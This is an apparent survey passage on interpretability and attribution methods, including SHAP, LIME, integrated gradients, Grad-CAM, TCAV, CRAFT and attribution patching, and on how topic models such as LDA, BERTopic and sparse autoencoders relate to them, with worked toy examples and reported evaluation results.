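Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose we add the features one at a time in random order and note how much the output changes when feature i joins. Its Shapley value is the average change over all orders:

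φ_i = the sum over all subsets S without i of |S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here d is the number of features and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. SHAP defines v(S) as the output we would expect if we knew only those features. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scores meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Exact calculation becomes impractical as d grows, because d features have 2^d subsets. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features.

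LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a simple surrogate model around one input. It makes many altered copies, for instance by deleting random words or replacing patches of an image with the average of neighbouring pixels, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d,

where z_i is 1 if the copy keeps part i and 0 if it does not. The fit gives more weight to copies close to the original and penalises complicated surrogates.

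Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if we drop the penalty and choose the right weights. With four features, for example, a copy of the input that keeps one or three of them must count twice as much as a copy that keeps two. LIME's weights are a rule of thumb, so its scores may not add up to the output.

### Why the scores disagree

Two sound methods can give different results. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives the first feature the full score of 1, because that feature is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because the output rises only once both features have changed from their baseline values, whichever changes first. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two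 results is somewhat subjective.

The baseline matters just as much. If the output is the product of two features and the input is (1, 1), integrated gradients split the credit equally from a baseline of (0, 0) but give it all to the second feature from a baseline of (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey, who use this example, regard both results as correct answers to different questions. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

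SHAP also requires a definition of an absent feature. If two features always have the same value in real data, the usual approximation still runs the model on inputs where they differ, so the scores partly reflect how the model behaves on inputs that do not occur in practice.

### What the scores leave out

SHAP and LIME need only the model's outputs, so they work on a model whose hidden states are inaccessible. Gradient methods pass back through every layer to the input, but they produce only one number per input feature. Sundararajan and colleagues treat the steps in between as an "implementation detail". They require that two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores, whatever happens inside them.

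Integrated gradients is designed to produce the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. This is sensible for someone who wants to know what influenced a decision, but it means the method can't answer many of the questions in the previous sections. For example, Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers, and another network might do the same sums by moving around a circle. If both computed the same function, their scores wouldn't show this difference.

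### Grad-CAM and TCAV

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds a heat map from the hidden states of an image network. The values of one channel across the whole image form a grid, its feature map. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of a class score over all positions in map k to get a weight w_k, and then computes at each position

heat = ReLU(the sum over k of w_k × A_k),

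where A_k is the map's value at that position. Suppose one channel detects fur and has a weight of 2, while another detects grass and has a weight of −1. Where their values are 3 and 1, the heat is 5. Where they are 0 and 4, the sum is −4 and the heat is 0. The viewer learns that the first position mattered, but the sum has merged the channels, so the heat map does not show that fur was the reason.

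TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the concept separate. A researcher collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear probe to tell their hidden states from those of random images. The vector at right angles to the probe's boundary is the concept direction v. If g is the part of the network that turns the hidden state h into a class score, TCAV computes the derivative of that score along v:

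∇g(h) · v.

A positive value means that a small step towards stripes would raise the score for a class such as zebra. The TCAV score is the share of that class's images with a positive value. Fel and colleagues point out that collecting the example images takes a lot of work. The need for these images also limits TCAV to concepts that someone has thought of.

### What is present and what counted

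The toy matrix shows how factors and attribution fit together. Suppose the model's output is unit 1 minus unit 4. The row for "bank" is (2, 1, 1, 3), so its output is 2 − 3 = −1. The gradient of the output is (1, 0, 0, −1) for every token. Its dot product is 2 with the money direction, (2, 1, 0, 0), and −3 with the water direction, (0, 0, 1, 3). Multiplying these derivatives by the NMF weights gives each factor's contribution:

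| Token | Money | Water | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| loan | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 × (−3) = 0 | 4 |
| bank | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × (−3) = −3 | −1 |
| lake | 0 × 2 = 0 | 2 × (−3) = −6 | −6 |

The factor weights show that "bank" contains each pattern with a weight of 1, while the attribution shows that the water pattern contributed more to the output. If the output were only the value of unit 1, "bank" would still contain the water pattern, but that pattern would contribute nothing. In a real network, the grass in a photograph of a dog may likewise be present in the hidden state but contribute nothing to the output.

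TCAV uses only the derivatives, which cannot make this distinction on their own. The derivative for water is −3 even for "loan", which contains no water, because it measures what would happen if we added some.

The contributions also depend on the baseline and the factorisation. If we compare "bank" with "loan" instead of zero, money contributes −2 and water −3, which accounts for the drop in output from 4 to −1. With the two SVD directions, the contributions for "bank" are −2.6 and +1.6, which add up to the output of −1 but do not separate money from water.

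In this example, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same result when the baseline is zero, because the output is linear. In an image classifier, this holds only for the second-to-last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the units. Fel and colleagues proved that for this layer, gradient times input, integrated gradients and two methods based on removing concepts all rank the concepts optimally, as measured by how quickly the score changes when concepts are removed or restored in order of importance. The estimates were generally less faithful in earlier layers of ResNet-50.

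### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) combines factorisation and attribution. It collects images that the model assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, cuts them into crops and applies NMF to the crops' hidden states. Each factor is a candidate concept, which the user sees as the crops with the highest weights. If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their states at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the concept's parts.

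To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the weight of each concept by a random number M_i between 0 and 1, rebuilds the hidden state and runs the rest of the network. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

S_i = (the average variance of Y when all M except M_i are fixed) / (the total variance of Y),

where Y is the output. For "bank" in the toy example, Y = 2M₁ − 3M₂. The variance of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/12, so money accounts for 4/12 and water for 9/12 of a total of 13/12. The indices are 0.31 and 0.69. They have no sign, so they do not reveal that water lowered the output. If concepts interact, the interaction counts towards each of them and the indices can add up to more than 1.

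Sobol indices identified influential concepts better than TCAV's scores did. In a test on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts from the hidden states in order of importance lowered the class score faster with the Sobol ranking than with TCAV's.

CRAFT can also show where a concept occurs in an image. It calculates how the concept's weight would change with each pixel and passes these derivatives to a heat-map method such as Grad-CAM, which produces a separate map for each concept. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. These concepts offer a plausible explanation that an ordinary heat map could not have provided. But people chose the names "dirt" and "ski pants" by looking at top examples, so the names are uncertain.

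In later work, Fel and colleagues scored the concepts for each image separately and plotted the scores with UMAP, so that images the network classifies for similar reasons tend to lie close together. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90 per cent of images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40 per cent of the time.

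### Do concepts help people more than heat maps?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heat maps help people predict a model. They recruited 1,150 people online and gave each of them one of three tasks:

- In the first, a biased classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background.
- In the second, a classifier told apart leaves from two plant families that non-experts cannot distinguish by shape.
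- In the third, ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

Participants went through three rounds. In each, they saw five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, an explanation. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without explanations, so an explanation could not simply give away the answer. Each group had about 30 people and saw at most one kind of explanation. A control group saw heat maps unrelated to the model.

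The utility score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped. Fel, Picard and colleagues later ran the same tasks with CRAFT and with ACE, an older method that finds concepts by k-means:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated heat map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
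| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with concept heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT clearly helped most with the biased classifier. After the last round, participants who had used it predicted the model's output correctly 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 84.1 per cent for Grad-CAM and 62.9 per cent without explanations. On the leaf task, its advantage is too small to mean much, since two other heat-map methods scored 1.13. ACE did no better than a typical heat map on either task, so showing people concepts is not enough by itself.

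No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggested that heat maps fail there because they show which parts of an image influence a model but not which features it detects in them, and the important regions of the two foxes look alike. CRAFT was built to show those features, so it should have helped if this were the whole explanation, but its users did worse than people who had no explanations. The concepts may have been too coarse, or the network may rely on differences that people cannot see or describe. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, addressed a version of the second possibility by training networks to imitate human explanations, which also made them more accurate.

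Other evidence is mixed too. Colin and colleagues describe a study on synthetic images in which the researchers knew exactly which attributes biased the classifier. Concept-based explanations did not help people find those attributes. Colin and colleagues also found that heat maps with better scores on a standard measure of faithfulness were no more useful to participants, and possibly less useful.

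Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested whether the concepts were coherent. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. The 36 experts were right 70 per cent of the time and the 37 laypeople 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. With the finer concepts from an earlier layer, the scores rose to 75 and 67 per cent, although the rise for experts could be due to chance. The test shows that people can see what a group of crops has in common. But random directions in BERT also had coherent top examples, so coherence is weak evidence that the network uses a concept.

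### One set of techniques or two enterprises?

Researchers also attribute outputs to training examples and to parts of a model. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these fields use the same few techniques under different names:

| Technique | Inputs | Training examples | Model components |
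|---|---|---|---|
| Change one item | Occlusion | Leave-one-out | Activation patching |
| Average over subsets | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Gradient times input | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

In the first row, occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square, and leave-one-out retrains the model without one example. Activation patching runs the model on an intact input and a corrupted one, copies a single hidden state from the first run into the second and measures how much of the original output returns. Attribution patching estimates the same effect without doing the copying:

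(h intact − h corrupted) · ∂f/∂h,

with the gradient taken from the corrupted run. If "bank" is the intact state in the toy example and "loan" the corrupted one, the result is (−2, −1, 1, 3) · (1, 0, 0, −1) = −5. This is exactly the total we found when we used "loan" as the baseline for attribution to the factors. The two fields developed the methods separately, but the arithmetic is the same.

Zhang and colleagues are therefore right about how the methods compute scores, but they explain much less about where the things being scored come from. Pixels and training examples are given in advance, but someone has to find the money and water factors first, and a different factorisation leads to different scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that work with sparse autoencoders does not fit their three groups of techniques. Flat maps and written descriptions do not fit either, because they do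 not divide up credit for an output.

The opposing view is that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner computations, is separate from explainable AI. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) hold a moderate version of this view in *Unboxing the Black Box*. They associate explainability with why a system gave an output and interpretability with how the system works, but they still count mechanistic interpretability as a distinct programme within explainable AI. Barez and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply, requiring a mechanistic analysis to engage with a model's internals and use interventions to support causal claims. They add that attribution begins to overlap with mechanistic work when researchers apply it to internal representations.

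Whether a method uses hidden states and whether it intervenes are two criteria that do not divide the methods neatly by field. LIME intervenes only on inputs, while a t-SNE map uses hidden states without changing anything. CRAFT comes from explainable AI, but it alters factors of a hidden state and measures the effect on the output, so its importance scores arguably meet both criteria.

The two fields share techniques for assigning credit, but explaining a mechanism requires additional evidence. CRAFT's scores can show that dirt counted towards "shovel", but not how the network got from one to the other. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Claude provides evidence about the order of the steps, which a list of scores does not.

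### Attribution in language models

Input attribution works for language models much as it does for images. Each token's embedding has many coordinates, so the token's score is usually the sum of the scores for those coordinates. Integrated gradients can use an embedding of zeros as the baseline, although this doesn't correspond to any word. Long answers are harder to explain because every generated token is a separate output with its own set of input scores.

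The survey by Barez and colleagues covers research up to mid-2026 and recommends input attribution for debugging and initial audits, but not for explaining a model's internal computation. It gives far more space to circuits, the networks of components behind a behaviour. Many methods for finding circuits rely on attribution to internal components. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes too long in a large model. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. Most of these methods explain a single generated token, so behaviour that develops over a long answer is still hard to trace.

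Attribution patching also has the weakness that integrated gradients were meant to fix. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), suppose the corrupted value is 2 and the intact value is 0. The gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect, but copying in the intact value would change the output from 1 to 0. Averaging the gradient along the line between the two values solves the problem here too, but requires more backward passes.

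Researchers have also applied training data attribution to large models. Zhang and colleagues cite influence calculations for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers increasingly use internal analysis to suggest where a behaviour came from and then check the training data, as they did with Claude's unexpected replies in Russian.

The Jacobian lens is closely related to gradient times input. Apart from the final normalisation, its score for a word is the hidden state multiplied by the gradient of the model's score for that word, averaged over many prompts. This strongly supports the view of Zhang and colleagues, because the lens comes from research on internal mechanisms and is meant to read a state, not to explain an output.

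The averaging also helps explain why the lens showed "Spanish" even when replacing it had no effect on how Claude continued the Spanish passage. An average over other prompts can show what a state tends to lead to, but not whether the model relies on it for the current task. A gradient for the actual prompt would better show whether it does.

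## How do these methods relate to topic modelling?

CRAFT uses NMF to find a set of concepts, which it then scores. NMF is also a standard method for topic modelling, the task of finding themes in a collection of documents. Some topic models now use the same data as interpretability methods, clustering the hidden states of language models. Some researchers also treat sparse autoencoders as topic models.

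### From word counts to topics

A topic model usually starts with a table that has one row for each document and one column for each word in the vocabulary. Each entry is the number of times the word occurs in the document. The table ignores word order, so researchers call it a bag-of-words representation. We can turn the toy activation matrix into such a table just by changing the labels:

| Document | credit | tax | boat | fish |
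|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Documents 1 and 2 are about finance, and documents 3 and 4 are about fishing. Document 5 might be a report on loans to a fishing village.

A topic is a probability distribution over words. To get topics from the two NMF directions, (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3), we divide each direction by the sum of its entries. The finance topic becomes (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0) and the fishing topic (0, 0, 1/4, 3/4). We also rescale the weights. Document 5 contains each direction once, but the finance direction accounts for three of its words and the fishing direction for four, so the document is 3/7 finance and 4/7 fishing. As a check, "fish" should make up 4/7 × 3/4 = 3/7 of the document, and three of its seven words are "fish".

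Latent semantic analysis (LSA), which dates from 1990, applies SVD to the same kind of table. Here it again needs a subtraction to describe document 3, and a negative amount of a theme is hard to interpret. For this reason, Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika (2020), in *Topic Space Trajectories*, chose NMF over LSA to trace the topics of 32 machine learning conferences and journals over 50 years. Their version of NMF scales topics and documents so that each adds up to 1, as in the example.

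Many topic models replace word counts with tf-idf weights. A word's tf-idf weight in a document is its count there multiplied by log(N/df), where N is the number of documents and df is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document gets a weight of zero, since log 1 = 0.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in 2003, starts from an imaginary process that could have produced the documents:

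1. Draw the document's topic shares, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to lists of shares that add up to 1.
2. Draw the number of words in the document.
3. For each word, draw a topic according to the shares, then draw the word from that topic.

If θ is (3/7, 4/7), each word has a 4/7 chance of coming from the fishing topic, and a word from that topic has a 3/4 chance of being "fish". The expected word frequencies are therefore the same weighted sum of topics as in NMF. But in LDA the actual counts are random, so another seven-word document with the same θ might contain five "fish" or none.

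The Dirichlet distribution has a parameter α for each topic. If every α is 1, every combination of topic shares is equally likely. Values below 1 favour documents in which a few topics dominate.

The process is an unrealistic account of how authors write, but it is useful because an algorithm can work backwards from the documents to the topics and shares that probably produced them. Gibbs sampling, a common choice, gives every word in every document a provisional topic, then revisits the words one at a time and chooses each word's topic again. The probability of choosing a topic depends on how common it is in the rest of the document and how common the word is in that topic elsewhere. Suppose "bank" is equally common in the finance and fishing topics, and finance accounts for 90 per cent of the other words in a document and fishing for the rest. The algorithm will assign "bank" to finance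 about 90 per cent of the time. LDA can therefore separate the two senses of a word without using word order, although a very short document has few other words to use as evidence. Schaefermeier and colleagues rejected LDA partly because their documents were abstracts.

### How to tell a good topic from a bad one

Readers normally see a topic as a list of its ten or twenty most probable words. A coherence score measures how strongly those words belong together. One widely used score is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

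NPMI(w, v) = log(p(w,v) / (p(w) p(v))) / (−log p(w,v)).

Here p(w) is the share of text passages that contain the word w, and p(w,v) is the share that contain both w and v. Suppose two words each occur in 10 per cent of passages. If they occur together in 1 per cent, as unrelated words would, the score is 0. If they occur together in 5 per cent, it is 0.54, and if they always occur together, it is 1. The topic's score is the average over pairs of its top words.

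In the intruder test, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009, an evaluator sees several words from one topic and one from another, and has to pick the odd one out. With five words from the topic and one intruder, guessing succeeds 16.7 per cent of the time. Fel, Picard and colleagues ran a similar test on CRAFT's image crops.

A model could score well on both measures by repeating one good topic fifty times, so researchers usually also report diversity, such as the share of distinct words among all the top words. Coherence scores are also only a substitute for human judgement. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) relies on NPMI but cites evidence that it may match human judgement only for older topic models, not neural ones.

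### Topics made from hidden states

A bag of words has no information about meaning, so a topic model can learn that "loan" is closer to "credit" than to "fish" only from which words appear in the same documents. Language models learn such similarities during training. BERTopic uses them by replacing each document's word counts with an embedding, a single vector that a language model typically makes by averaging its final hidden states over the document's tokens. BERTopic then reduces the number of dimensions with UMAP and groups the documents with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and leaves out isolated documents.

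The clusters do not come with words, so BERTopic combines all the documents in a cluster and gives each word t a weight in each cluster c:

weight(t, c) = tf(t,c) × log(1 + A/tf(t)),

where tf(t,c) is the word's count in the cluster, tf(t) its count in all clusters and A the average number of words per cluster. Suppose BERTopic puts documents 3, 4 and 5 of the toy table in one cluster and documents 1 and 2 in another. The clusters contain 19 and 9 words, so A is 14. In the larger cluster, "fish" gets a weight of 9.3, "boat" 6.0, "credit" 2.0 and "tax" 1.5. "Fish" occurs three times as often as "boat" there, but its weight is only about one and a half times as large because it is more common overall.

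BERTopic's main weakness, which Grootendorst acknowledges, is that it assigns each document to only one topic. In the example, it assigns all of document 5 to fishing, so the document's financial words are counted in the fishing topic. HDBSCAN can estimate how strongly a document belongs to each cluster, but BERTopic does not use these estimates when it forms the topics. UMAP may also distort the results, because it tends to even out the differences in density that HDBSCAN uses to find clusters.

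BERTopic's topics were much more coherent than those of the classical methods. On a collection of newsgroup posts, Grootendorst measured an average coherence (NPMI) of 0.166 for BERTopic, compared with 0.089 for NMF and 0.058 for LDA. On BBC news articles, the scores were 0.167, 0.012 and 0.014. NMF and LDA ran with default settings, which may have lowered their scores. Top2Vec, an earlier method that also clusters document embeddings, scored slightly higher than BERTopic on both collections when it used its usual embeddings. The gain over the classical methods therefore seems to come more from the embeddings and clustering than from BERTopic's word weights.

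Clustering tokens instead of documents allows a document to have more than one topic. In *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, Thompson and Mimno (2020) ran k-means on the hidden states of individual tokens from three language models. A document's topic shares are the shares of its tokens in each cluster. If the clusters separated finance from fishing, document 5 would have three of its seven tokens in one cluster and four in the other, which gives 3/7 and 4/7 again. Thompson and Mimno point out that this output has the same form as that of Gibbs sampling, which also assigns exactly one topic to each token.

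The researchers measured coherence by how often a cluster's words occurred together in newspaper articles. By this measure, BERT's clusters were about as coherent as LDA's topics when there were 50 or 100, and more coherent when there were 500. But LDA with 500 topics did better when the researchers counted co-occurrences in the collection itself, perhaps because it had fitted patterns peculiar to that collection. The clusters also reflected grammar. Both BERT and LDA separated metal the material from metal the music, but only BERT and GPT-2 separated the verb "land", which they grouped with "arrived" and "departed", from the noun.

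The results depend heavily on which hidden states are clustered. The last layer of GPT-2 produced bad topics because its vectors all point in nearly the same direction, which makes them hard for k-means to separate, while the layer before it worked well. RoBERTa, a model very similar to BERT, failed at every layer tested. One of its clusters consisted entirely of "game", "games" and "Game", while others were so general that they resembled the whole collection. Thompson and Mimno could not explain why RoBERTa did worse than BERT. RoBERTa generally outperforms BERT on language tasks, so poor clusters are not good evidence that a model lacks information about themes.

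In some neural topic models, the hidden layer represents the topics. In *Document Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimation*, Lauly, Zheng and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict each word of a document from the preceding words, regardless of their order. They then used the network's hidden state to summarise the document's themes.

### Topic methods as a description of the network

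The same tools can also describe a network. Billings (2017), in *Categorical Mixture Models on VGGNet activations*, applied LDA to the image classifier VGGNet by treating photographs as documents and units as words. A unit counted as present in a photograph if its value exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 100, four topics divided about 16,000 restaurant photographs surprisingly well, although neither LDA nor VGGNet had learned from the photographs' labels. In one topic, 97 per cent of the photographs showed the inside or outside of a restaurant, and in another, 99 per cent showed food. With a threshold of zero, the topics were unusable.

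It was much harder to say what the topics meant. Two of them consisted almost entirely of food, and their strongest units could not show how they differed. When Billings used as words the objects that VGGNet recognised, instead of its units, one topic contained "soup bowl" and "ladle" and another "ice cream" and "chocolate sauce". LDA can group units, but someone still has to find out what the units respond to. Billings wanted to sort photographs, not explain VGGNet, so the experiment reveals little about how the network uses these groups.

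In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) set out to explain a network. Earlier studies had mostly used probes to look for categories that linguists had defined in advance. Dalvi and colleagues instead grouped the final-layer hidden states of about 210,000 tokens from news articles into 1,000 clusters. Their method starts with each token in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variance within groups, which produces a tree of larger and larger clusters.

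Three annotators examined 279 of the clusters, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87 per cent) meaningful. Many were more specific than any standard category. For example, decimal numbers in percentages and in sums of money formed separate but neighbouring clusters in the tree. A less desirable cluster grouped "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" with "mothers" and "aunt", even in sentences that did not indicate anyone's sex.

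Only 30 per cent of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, meaning that at least 90 per cent of a cluster's tokens had the same tag. With nine broader parts of speech, the figure rose to 50 per cent. Looking only for parts of speech would therefore miss much of how BERT arranges words.

The 87 per cent is harder to interpret because clusters are groups of neighbours by design, so people should be able to find a theme in most of them. A shared theme is therefore weak evidence, as it was for the random directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues tested. The result shows that BERT's hidden states contain these distinctions, but not that BERT uses them to make predictions.

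### Deriving the SAE loss from a topic model

Girrbach and Akata (2026) propose a closer connection in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*. They describe an imaginary process, which they call the continuous topic model, that works like LDA's but produces document embeddings instead of words.

| LDA | Continuous topic model |
|---|---|
| Draw topic shares θ | Draw topic shares θ |
| Draw the number of words | Draw the number of contributions |
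| Draw a topic for each word | Draw a topic for each contribution |
| Draw the word from the topic | Draw a vector near the topic's direction and multiply it by a random strength |
| Count the words | Add up the contributions and some random noise |

They then show that, under three assumptions, an SAE's training loss measures how improbable a set of feature weights is, given the embedding. The weights that minimise the loss are therefore the most probable ones. The assumptions are:

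- Each embedding is the sum of a huge number of tiny contributions whose total stays finite.
- Every contribution from a topic points exactly along that topic's direction.
- Given the topic shares, the total strengths of different topics are independent of each other.

Let s be the total strength of all the contributions to an embedding D. The first assumption leads to a gamma distribution for s, with a shape κ and a rate β. Each topic's part of s varies around its share in θ, and for large κ it stays close to that share. The total strength of topic k is then roughly a_k = s × θ_k, and the embedding is

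D = Wa + noise,

where the columns of W are the topic directions. Apart from a constant, Wa is exactly what an SAE's decoder computes, with a as the feature weights.

To find the most probable a for a given embedding, we minimise the negative logarithm of its probability. If σ² is the variance of the noise, this is, up to a constant,

‖D − Wa‖²/(2σ²) + βs + (1 − κ) log s + the sum over k of (1 − α_k) log θ_k.

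The first term comes from the noise, the next two from the distribution of s and the last from the Dirichlet distribution of θ. If we set κ = 1 and every α_k = 1, both logarithmic terms disappear. The shares add up to 1, so s is the sum of the entries of a, and we are left with

‖D − Wa‖²/(2σ²) + β × (the sum of the entries of a).

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss from the section on factorisation, with λ = 2σ²β. The sum of the entries is the L1 penalty, which shrinks the weights. In the new reading, it shrinks them because the model assigns higher probability to small total strengths than to large ones. Girrbach and Akata give a similar argument for TopK SAEs, replacing the first assumption with a fixed number of active topics.

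The least secure step in the derivation is replacing each topic's actual part of the total strength with its share in θ. This requires a large κ, but the derivation later sets κ to 1. In a document that is half finance and half fishing, each topic's part of the total typically differs from 50 per cent by about 5 percentage points when κ = 100. When κ = 1, one of the two topics supplies more than 75 per cent of the total two-thirds of the time. The SAE loss therefore fits the simplified model, D = Wa + noise, but at κ = 1 that model is a poor approximation of the process it came from.

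We can also derive the same loss without assuming topics. It follows from any model that adds normally distributed noise to a weighted sum of fixed directions, provided that the weights are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The topic-model derivation therefore shows that we can consistently interpret an SAE as a topic model, but it does not rule out other interpretations.

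### How good are the topics?

An SAE trained on document embeddings learns thousands of features but doesn't link them to words. To turn these features into ordinary topics, Girrbach and Akata keep the SAE fixed and learn a word distribution for each feature, so that a document's feature weights predict its words. A general background distribution supplies 30 per cent of the prediction, so the features don't have to account for words that are common in all documents. Finally, they use k-means to merge features with similar words into the desired number of topics. Changing that number does not require retraining the SAE.

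They compared the SAE topics with those from eight neural topic models on newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets. With 50 topics, a judge found the intruder 54.3 per cent of the time for the SAE topics and 44.6 per cent for the best alternative. With 500 topics, the figures were 40.5 and 31.8 per cent. The SAE topics also received the highest coherence ratings on average and were the second most diverse.

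The averages hide large differences between the datasets. CombinedTM, a topic model that also uses embeddings, had the second-best average with 500 topics:

| Dataset (500 topics) | SAE topics | CombinedTM |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 36.8% | 43.5% |
| Film reviews | 35.0% | 16.9% |
| Restaurant reviews | 37.9% | 43.3% |
| News stories | 54.2% | 38.3% |
| Tweets | 38.7% | 17.1% |

CombinedTM did better than the SAE on two datasets but no better than guessing on two others. On those two, other models did better than CombinedTM but worse than the SAE. The SAE's main advantage is therefore that it works reasonably well on every dataset, which matters because users rarely know in advance which method will fail.

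The judge in these tests was a language model, Phi-4. Girrbach and Akata cite earlier work in which such models' judgements agreed with people's, but no people took part in this evaluation. They also used Phi-4 to rate whether the topics a model assigned to a document were relevant to it. Phi-4 rated 38.3 per cent of the SAE's topics as relevant, compared with 29.0 per cent for the next-best model. Girrbach and Akata suggest that these rates are low because many relevant topics are too broad for a judge to recognise.

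The comparison leaves out BERTopic because it gives each document at most one topic. That is a good reason to exclude it from the relevance test, but not from the intruder test, which uses only a topic's words. The omission matters because BERTopic has been one of the strongest competitors in other comparisons of coherence.

The same method works for images if a model first writes captions to supply the words. Applied to four large image datasets, it showed that ImageNet contains far more animals and plants, and far fewer people, than three collections gathered from the web. These are findings about the datasets, but they depend on what the embeddings capture and how accurate the captions are.

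### Counting features instead of words

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, describe mechanistic topic models, which use SAE features as the vocabulary rather than treating each feature as a topic. They run a document through Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, and apply an existing SAE to the hidden state of every token at layer 10. For each feature, they count the tokens on which its value is above the 80th percentile of its non-zero values. If that threshold is 5 and a document's four tokens have values of 0, 2, 6 and 9, the count is 2.

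These counts form a table with one row per document and one column per feature, so standard topic models can use it in place of a table of words. Zheng and colleagues adapted LDA, BERTopic and a neural model called ETM to do this. Each topic is a set of weights on features, and readers see the written descriptions of the features with the largest weights or a one-sentence summary of them. For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, ordinary LDA and the adapted version both found a religious topic. The adapted version also found topics about history and race, while ordinary LDA's other topics were about poetry in general.

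Before the method builds topics, a language model removes features whose descriptions concern things like grammar, formatting or programming, which leaves about 8,750 of the SAE's roughly 16,000. Without this filtering, the topics were poor. The topics therefore depend on automatically written feature descriptions, which can be wrong.

Zheng and colleagues compared topics made of words with topics made of descriptions by showing GPT-4.1 a document and the topics that two models had assigned to it, then asking which set described it better. They converted the results into Elo scores, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. They tested eight datasets, each with full lists and with summaries. A mechanistic model came first in 14 of these 16 comparisons, and mechanistic models beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48. The lead was largest on short Reddit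 comments, poems and stories, where it averaged 195 points.

Any preference the judge might have for phrases over single words is unlikely to fully explain these results. When every model's topics appeared as one-sentence summaries, a mechanistic model still came first on seven of the eight datasets. On summaries of US bills, the judge preferred plain word lists to feature descriptions, probably because legislation has a precise vocabulary. In a separate study with 68 people and two of the datasets, the models' scores from people had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95 with their scores from GPT-4.1.

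Results on the usual measures are more mixed. A word-based model received the highest coherence rating on all five standard datasets, and on four of them it was BERTopic. Mechanistic models received the highest ratings only on the comments, poems and stories. This need not contradict the Elo scores, because a list of closely related words can be very coherent but uninformative about a particular poem.

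Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the mechanistic LDA topics were just new descriptions of ordinary LDA topics, by comparing how strongly each topic occurred across documents. On the bills and Wikipedia articles, more than 70 per cent of the mechanistic LDA topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with an ordinary LDA topic. On the poems and comments, almost none did. Zheng and colleagues interpret the poem and comment topics as new, which is plausible, but the correlations would also be low if ordinary LDA had found mostly noise in such short texts.

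### Themes or steerable directions?

Girrbach and Akata conclude from their derivation that SAE features are themes that combine to explain an embedding, rather than separate mechanisms that researchers can use to steer a model. They mention other researchers' disappointing results from steering models with SAEs, but did no steering experiments themselves. Zheng and colleagues did steering experiments and report that they succeeded.

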